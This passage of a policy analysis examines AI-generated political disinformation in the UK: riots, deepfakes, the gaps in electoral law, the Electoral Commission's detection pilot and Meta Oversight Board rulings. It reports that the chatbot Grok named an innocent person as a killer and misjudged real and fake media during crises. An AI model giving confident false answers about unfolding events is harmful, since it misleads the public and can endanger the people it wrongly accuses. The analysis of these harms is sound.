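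It is unclear how much of this was due to AI. Anyone can type a false name, and the evidence about how the site was built does not show that an AI system invented this one. AI did make it cheap to run something that looked like a news outlet with hardly any staff. But recommendation algorithms and influential political figures were responsible for much of the spread, as Poland Insight noted, and Stockwell had said much the same about disinformation in the UK election. In a public comment to the body that reviews Meta's content decisions (Stockwell, 2025, *Meta Oversight Board*), he cited an analysis suggesting that xenophobic AI material with violent themes was three times as likely to be viewed during the riots as material made without AI. That figure is worrying, but it does not show that anyone rioted because of what they saw.

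The point about money is better supported, because Southport was not the only case. After a driver rammed a car into crowds at Liverpool FC's victory parade in 2025, people online speculated that the driver was an immigrant or asylum seeker. Stockwell wrote in *Riot Starter* that fake accounts, apparently trying to earn money from engagement, produced 40% of those posts. People who post such things for money don't need to hold any political view, so appeals to civic duty are unlikely to stop them.

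In other crises, the harm fell on particular people. After the shooting of the American activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, internet users ran blurry FBI photographs of the suspect through AI tools that sharpen images. The tools invented details, and in some versions changed the man's shirt and the shape of his face. X's chatbot Grok also named an innocent person as the killer. Even when unintended, mistakes like these could send police or vigilantes after the wrong person.

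Governments have also used fakes. During the Israel-Iran conflict of June 2025, Israel's foreign minister posted an AI-generated video that appeared to show a precise strike on the gates of Evin prison in Tehran. The real bombing did much more damage and killed civilians. Stockwell reported concerns that the video was meant to distract from credible claims of human rights violations. This is close to the liar's dividend, except that the official did not need to call the real evidence fake, because a version showing less damage was already circulating.

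The report's central recommendation is that the UK government adopt a crisis response strategy specifically for AI. According to Horton, this would include indicators for monitoring AI threats, severity thresholds at which officials would escalate their response, and formal arrangements for sharing data with AI companies. The report also recommends that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, set up channels for sharing threat intelligence. It calls on Ofcom to look at the financial incentives behind AI disinformation in its consultation on fraudulent advertising, which was due in summer 2026. It also recommends that the government give schools, universities and the public guidance on checking facts, and that when users ask about an incident that is still unfolding, chatbots show a pop-up warning that their answers are not reliable.

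The request to Ofcom fits the evidence from Southport and Liverpool best, because it targets the reason many of these accounts and sites exist. The pop-up is a modest but sensible idea, because Grok has called a fake image from the Bondi Beach attack authentic and a real Metropolitan Police video of a protest fake. The second error got two million views, according to The Independent. The pop-up is also less likely to cause general suspicion than a warning about deepfakes at large, because it covers only one kind of answer at one kind of moment.

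Stockwell also hopes that AI can help in a crisis. After the Southport riots, an analytics tool called SMART showed how quickly false claims had spread and where in the UK they were concentrated. He also points to DebunkBot, a chatbot tested by Costello and colleagues, which reduced about 2,000 participants' confidence in a conspiracy theory by 20%, in some cases for two months. But DebunkBot was countering established theories, for which plenty of evidence was available. In the first hours after an attack, such evidence is often not yet available, and a chatbot that searches for it online can encounter the same rumours as everyone else.

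## Where does Stockwell think UK law falls short, and what has changed?

Someone who posts a deepfake the day before a UK election, showing a candidate withdrawing, might be committing several offences. But each offence has conditions that the person might not meet, and no court would reach a verdict until long after the vote. Stockwell told Parliament in January 2025 that nobody properly understood whether the law was adequate, because Parliament had passed much of it before the technology existed.

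### What the law covers

Under section 106 of the Representation of the People Act 1983, it is an offence to make or publish a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct in order to affect the result of an election. People who believed the statement, and had reasonable grounds to, have a defence. The offence applies to statements in any medium, so it covers deepfakes as well as leaflets. It does not cover false claims that are purely about a candidate's politics.

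A withdrawal is hard to describe as personal conduct, but the same section makes it a separate offence to knowingly publish a false statement that a candidate has withdrawn in order to get another candidate elected. The offence long predates AI, but it depends on the publisher's purpose. A rival's supporter who posted the video would probably be guilty, but someone who posted it as a joke, to earn advertising money or to make British elections look chaotic might not be.

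The Elections Act 2022 rewrote the offence of undue influence, which mainly concerns threats and other pressure on voters. It now also covers acts designed to deceive someone about the administration of an election in order to affect how or whether people vote. The offence fits well if the fake candidate announces both that they are quitting and that the election is cancelled, as in the Connolly video. If the candidate only announces that they are quitting, a defence lawyer could argue that the lie is about a person and not about how the election is run.

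The same Act contains the rules on digital imprints. These apply to paid adverts from anyone, but to unpaid posts only when they come from parties, candidates and certain other campaigners. An ordinary user who posts the video for free doesn't need an imprint.

The Online Safety Act 2023 created a false communications offence, which requires the sender to know that the message is false and to intend it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to a likely audience. Whoever made the video knows it is false, but tricking people out of a vote is not obviously psychological or physical harm. The Act requires platforms to take down illegal content once they know about it, but they have no general duty to remove content for adults that is merely false. A moderator would therefore have to guess an anonymous poster's motive with only a few hours left.

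Going to court afterwards does little to help the candidate. A court can void an election if illegal practices were so widespread that they may reasonably be supposed to have affected the result, but a losing candidate would have the same difficulty as CETaS in showing how a fake affected votes.

The best protection in this example may be a procedural rule. Candidates in UK elections cannot withdraw once nominations have closed, which happens weeks before polling day, and their names stay on the ballot paper. A journalist or official can therefore call the video false without analysing it.

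UK law offers less protection outside election campaigns. In October 2025, a deepfake appeared to show the Conservative MP George Freeman defecting to Reform UK. Freeman complained to the Metropolitan Police, which decided that the clip fell short of a criminal offence (Mortimer, 2026, *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*). The electoral offences would have been hard to apply because no general election was under way. Freeman could in theory have sued for defamation, but this is expensive and the people who post such videos are often anonymous. The case supports Stockwell's point that these threats are not confined to official election periods.

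### A review or a ban?

Stockwell wanted the Ministry of Justice to review whether existing laws were enough to deter people from misusing AI in elections or whether Parliament needed to reform them. Stockwell's Intersec summary of the November 2024 report included defamation and privacy law in this request. The request was one of many proposals for limiting the creation and spread of false content, counteracting the way people engage with it, and helping society expose it.

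Others also wanted the law updated. In June 2024 Matthew Feeney of the Centre for Policy Studies, a think tank, recommended updating existing laws instead of writing new ones about deepfakes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK General Election*. The Speaker's Conference, a group of MPs examining candidates' security, also called for a review of electoral law. The committee that received Stockwell's evidence concluded that electoral law and policy "has struggled to keep pace" with misinformation, as Full Fact (2026) noted. Because so many people asked for similar changes, it is difficult to credit any particular development to Stockwell.

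The Ministry of Justice does not appear to have announced such a review. The government did introduce a Representation of the People Bill, which would lower the voting age to 16 and make other changes to elections. It reached the House of Lords on 3 September 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026), and peers were still examining it in early December.

The Bill contained nothing on deepfakes when MPs first debated it, and Full Fact's *Second reading briefing* called it a potential "missed opportunity". The charity later told MPs that key amendments on media literacy and online safety had failed because they were outside the Bill's scope. *Loose ends* (Kambo, 2026) reported that in late November the Electoral Commission was also asking for a stronger Bill.

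On 30 November, several peers called for a ban on AI-generated fake video or audio of politicians and candidates. Ministers refused, saying there is no "reliable" way to tell what is AI-generated.

That is a good argument against making platforms delete whatever a detector flags, but a weaker one against punishing people who make harmful fakes, because a court can hear from the person depicted and examine the suspect's devices. Nobody needs a detector in the withdrawal example, since the candidate is still standing for election. The electoral offences already depend on whether a statement is false, not on how someone produced it.

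Neither Stockwell's evidence nor his summary of the November 2024 report asks for a ban, so the refusal did not reject his own proposals. The report did ask the government to coordinate benchmarks for deepfake detection tools. Benchmarks would show how unreliable detection is for different kinds of content, though they would not make it reliable. Ministers would need that information before deciding whether the tools should be used.

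Parliament has gone further on sexual deepfakes. Sharing them without consent was already an offence, and in May 2025 peers were settling the details of new offences of creating and requesting them. By then, the debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) was mostly about a defence of "reasonable excuse", which the government agreed to review. The Bill became law that June.

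These offences depend on whether the person shown consented, regardless of whether anyone believed the image was real. That makes them easier to apply than a law on political deception and well suited to the abuse of women politicians that Stockwell described to the committee, but they do not help someone in Freeman's position.

### Who is responsible for stopping a fake?

Stockwell also told the committee that the roles of Ofcom and the Electoral Commission in dealing with AI-generated falsehoods were unclear. Both have legal duties during elections, but he cited concerns about whether they had the powers, money and plans to deal with a serious attack. He wanted the AI Central Risk Function, a team in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, to work with them to find the gaps.

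The Electoral Commission has since gone ahead with its own system. It ran the May 2026 pilot with the Accelerated Capability Environment, a Home Office unit, according to Eichler (2026), in *Electoral Commission launches deepfake detection pilot ahead of May elections*. The commission gave false videos of a candidate withdrawing as one example of what it was looking for. It can refer serious cases to the police and ask platforms to remove them, but it cannot order platforms to do so.

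The next version is meant to warn a candidate or party within three hours of a serious deepfake appearing, because a deepfake takes about that long to go viral. Ball reported that Rangarajan, the commission's chief executive, calls the approach "perpetrator neutral". Finding the culprit takes weeks or months, so the commission concentrates on telling the people affected.

This could work well for a video posted at noon on the day before the poll, because the candidate would know by mid-afternoon and could publish a denial that evening. But if a video were posted at seven in the evening on polling day, the warning might arrive just as voting ends at ten. People also have to stay involved, because most of the posts the software flagged in the pilot turned out not to be seriously misleading. The published figures do not include how many deepfakes it missed.

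Rangarajan has since confirmed much of what Stockwell said about unclear roles. He told the October conference event that it was "not obvious" that his commission should do major social media monitoring, and that other bodies could do it better. He also said the commission was trying to apply laws from 1983 and 2000 that were "very out of date". He believes that at least one platform's algorithm has shown political bias during a UK campaign, by promoting some views and suppressing others, and that British law has no remedy for this. A system that looks for individual deepfakes could not detect that kind of interference.

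In May 2026 Stockwell discussed the pilot's results with MPs. A web search found no comment from him on the Bill, the refusal of a ban or the three-hour alerts, though he may have made some.

### Would it help to label edited adverts?

The most specific legal change in Stockwell's evidence is the provenance record for digitally edited campaign adverts, which would tell voters what an imprint does not. He wanted the government to introduce it by amending section 54 of the Elections Act. (The duty to include an imprint is in section 41, so Parliament would presumably have to change that too.)

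The proposal has the advantage that nobody has to detect AI or decide what is true, because the campaign supplies the record. If Mark Matlock had used his altered photograph in an advert under this rule, voters could have checked what he had changed, and a rumour that he did not exist might have been easier to answer.

But Stockwell's wording covers basic editing software as well as AI. Nearly every modern advert has been cropped, brightened or captioned, so nearly all would need a record, and voters would learn little from seeing one. A rule limited to edits that change what a person appears to say or do would be more useful, though regulators would have to decide which edits counted.

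Records are also easy to lose. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, explains in its ruling *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* that some AI tools never attach the necessary data and that users can easily strip it out before posting. So a missing record proves nothing about an ordinary post. It would mean more in a paid advert, because a platform could refuse to run adverts without one. But that rule wouldn't stop someone faking a candidate's withdrawal, who would use an ordinary post instead.

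The November 2024 report also proposed attaching records automatically to content from government and other trusted sources. This is a better use of the technology in the withdrawal example, because an official who wants voters to believe a correction has a reason to keep the record intact. There is little sign of progress on either idea. In June 2026 the Bishop of Leicester was still asking ministers whether they were pressing other countries for common provenance standards, according to Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Leicester asks about combatting AI deepfakes* (2026).

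### Data for researchers and lessons for the public

Two proposals under "empowering society" matter more than their place at the end of the list suggests. One would require platforms to give trusted UK researchers data on harmful disinformation campaigns. This data would help researchers measure effects on votes and let them test Rangarajan's claim about algorithms.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which also contains the sexual deepfake offences, gives ministers the power to regulate researchers' access to information about online safety. This is a step towards what Stockwell wanted, but it has no effect until ministers make the regulations, which would determine who qualifies and what they can see. Access has got worse in at least one respect. Niamh McIntyre of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism commented on the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* (2026) that journalists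 have struggled to measure commercial AI content on Facebook since Meta withdrew CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how posts spread.

The other proposal was for compulsory lessons in primary and secondary schools on deepfakes, checking content and how algorithms work, with materials on the same topics for adults. The report recommended making the lessons compulsory because surveys showed that very few people had used the voluntary resources already available, as Carter noted. The Representation of the People Bill would have been a natural place for such a duty, since it gives 16-year-olds the vote, but the media literacy amendments were among those that failed.

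### What Meta's Oversight Board decided

Platforms can act faster than courts, and they can remove or label legal content. Stockwell addressed them directly in November 2025, in a submission to the Oversight Board about AI-generated content in the Israel-Iran conflict. Stockwell acknowledged that research was still lacking on which responses work, then suggested building fact-checking into the apps. In Taiwan, users of the messaging app LINE can send links to a chatbot, which compares them with claims fact-checkers have already examined and lets users forward anything new to a person. The chatbot received more than 230,000 submissions about possible health disinformation during the pandemic. Meta ran a similar service on WhatsApp during India's 2024 election.

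These services help people who already doubt what they are seeing and take the trouble to ask. Usage figures like LINE's show that such people exist, but not that the service reached people who believed the fakes.

The Board published its decision on 10 March 2026. The case concerned a fake video of destruction in Haifa, which a Facebook page posing as a news source had posted from the Philippines. The video had more than 700,000 views and six users reported it, but nobody at Meta reviewed it until the Board took up the case. The Board cited the Alan Turing Institute's comment as evidence of how fast such content had spread in the war. It decided that Meta should have applied a "High Risk AI" label, and called for separate rules on AI content, better detection tools and much more frequent labelling. Its recommendations did not include the in-app service Stockwell had suggested.

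In September the Board ruled on a case much closer to Stockwell's work on elections, though neither he nor CETaS is among the published commenters. A Facebook user had posted an AI-generated video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland seemed to say that refugees were welcome even if they committed rape. The councillor reported it, but Meta's systems sent neither her report nor her appeal to a human reviewer. Meta explained in its *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) that it does not protect adult public figures from unwanted manipulated images, and that the video seemed to be meant as comedy.

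According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the Board ordered Meta to remove the video because the majority found that it was hate speech against refugees, not because it faked the councillor's words. As misinformation, it would have warranted only a "High Risk AI" label. It could have stayed up under the bullying rules, which protect politicians less than private citizens. By the same reasoning, a fake video of the councillor confessing to fraud would probably have stayed online.

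So the ruling helps candidates less than it first appears to. It also came ten months after the post, when the video and the album containing it had already received just over 5,000 views. Constantin (2026) reported in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* that the Board called Meta's rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" for the rise of AI content and gave the company 60 days to respond to nine recommendations from this and a related case. Meta has to obey the order to remove the video but does not have to adopt the recommendations.

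Meta's existing rules might deal with a fake withdrawal better than the councillor's case suggests. The company says it removes misinformation likely to interfere with the functioning of political processes, and a false announcement on the eve of a poll would seem to qualify. But the rule only helps if someone reviews the report in time.

### The case against tighter rules

The Oversight Board has ruled that misleading content "is not in itself a legitimate reason to restrict freedom of expression". It uses a test from international human rights law, which requires a restriction to be clear, serve a legitimate aim and be the least intrusive effective measure. Under that test, labelling is usually preferable to removal, and a blanket ban on deepfakes of politicians looks hard to defend.

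Some political deepfakes are useful or funny. Stockwell's evidence to Parliament mentions climate campaigners who used one in 2024 to point out how few questions about the environment came up in the election debates. It also suggests that AI could help candidates reach voters in other languages. A ban would need exceptions for satire and for politicians who alter their own image, and someone would have to decide what counted as satire. Meta and the Board had plenty of time to consider the councillor video, yet one thought it was probably comedy and the other thought it was a realistic fake that could deceive the public. A junior moderator with a queue of reports is unlikely to make these judgments more reliably.

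The Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law, a Ukrainian organisation, suggested in its comment on the case that satire should be exempt from labelling only if the post clearly signals that it is invented. This is a reasonable compromise, though many jokes work because they seem serious for the first few seconds.

Labels are also weak because they depend on honesty. Meta can automatically label only still images. For video and audio, it relies on users to disclose that they used AI, or on its policy staff to identify the post. People who set out to deceive do not disclose this, so the burden falls mainly on campaigners and comedians who follow the rules.

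McIntyre argued in her comment that Meta should first address the money creators make from pages like Britain Today. One creator in Pakistan told her organisation he had earned $1,500 a month from that page, a figure it could not verify. Taking away that income would leave people free to post what they like and would not require anyone to separate satire from lies. It would not deter people with political motives, but it fits Stockwell's 2026 request that Ofcom examine the financial incentives behind AI disinformation.

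Free expression is also the reason the old electoral offences are so narrow. Their conditions about purpose and honest belief let some people who spread fakes escape punishment, but they also protect voters who repeat a rumour in good faith. The gap in the withdrawal offence would be the easiest to close. Parliament could make it illegal to knowingly publish a false claim that a candidate has withdrawn in order to deceive voters, whoever stood to benefit. Stockwell has not proposed this, but the kind of review he asked for could consider it. The change would restrict free speech very little, because whether a candidate is still standing is a matter of record, and an obvious joke would not be an attempt to deceive.
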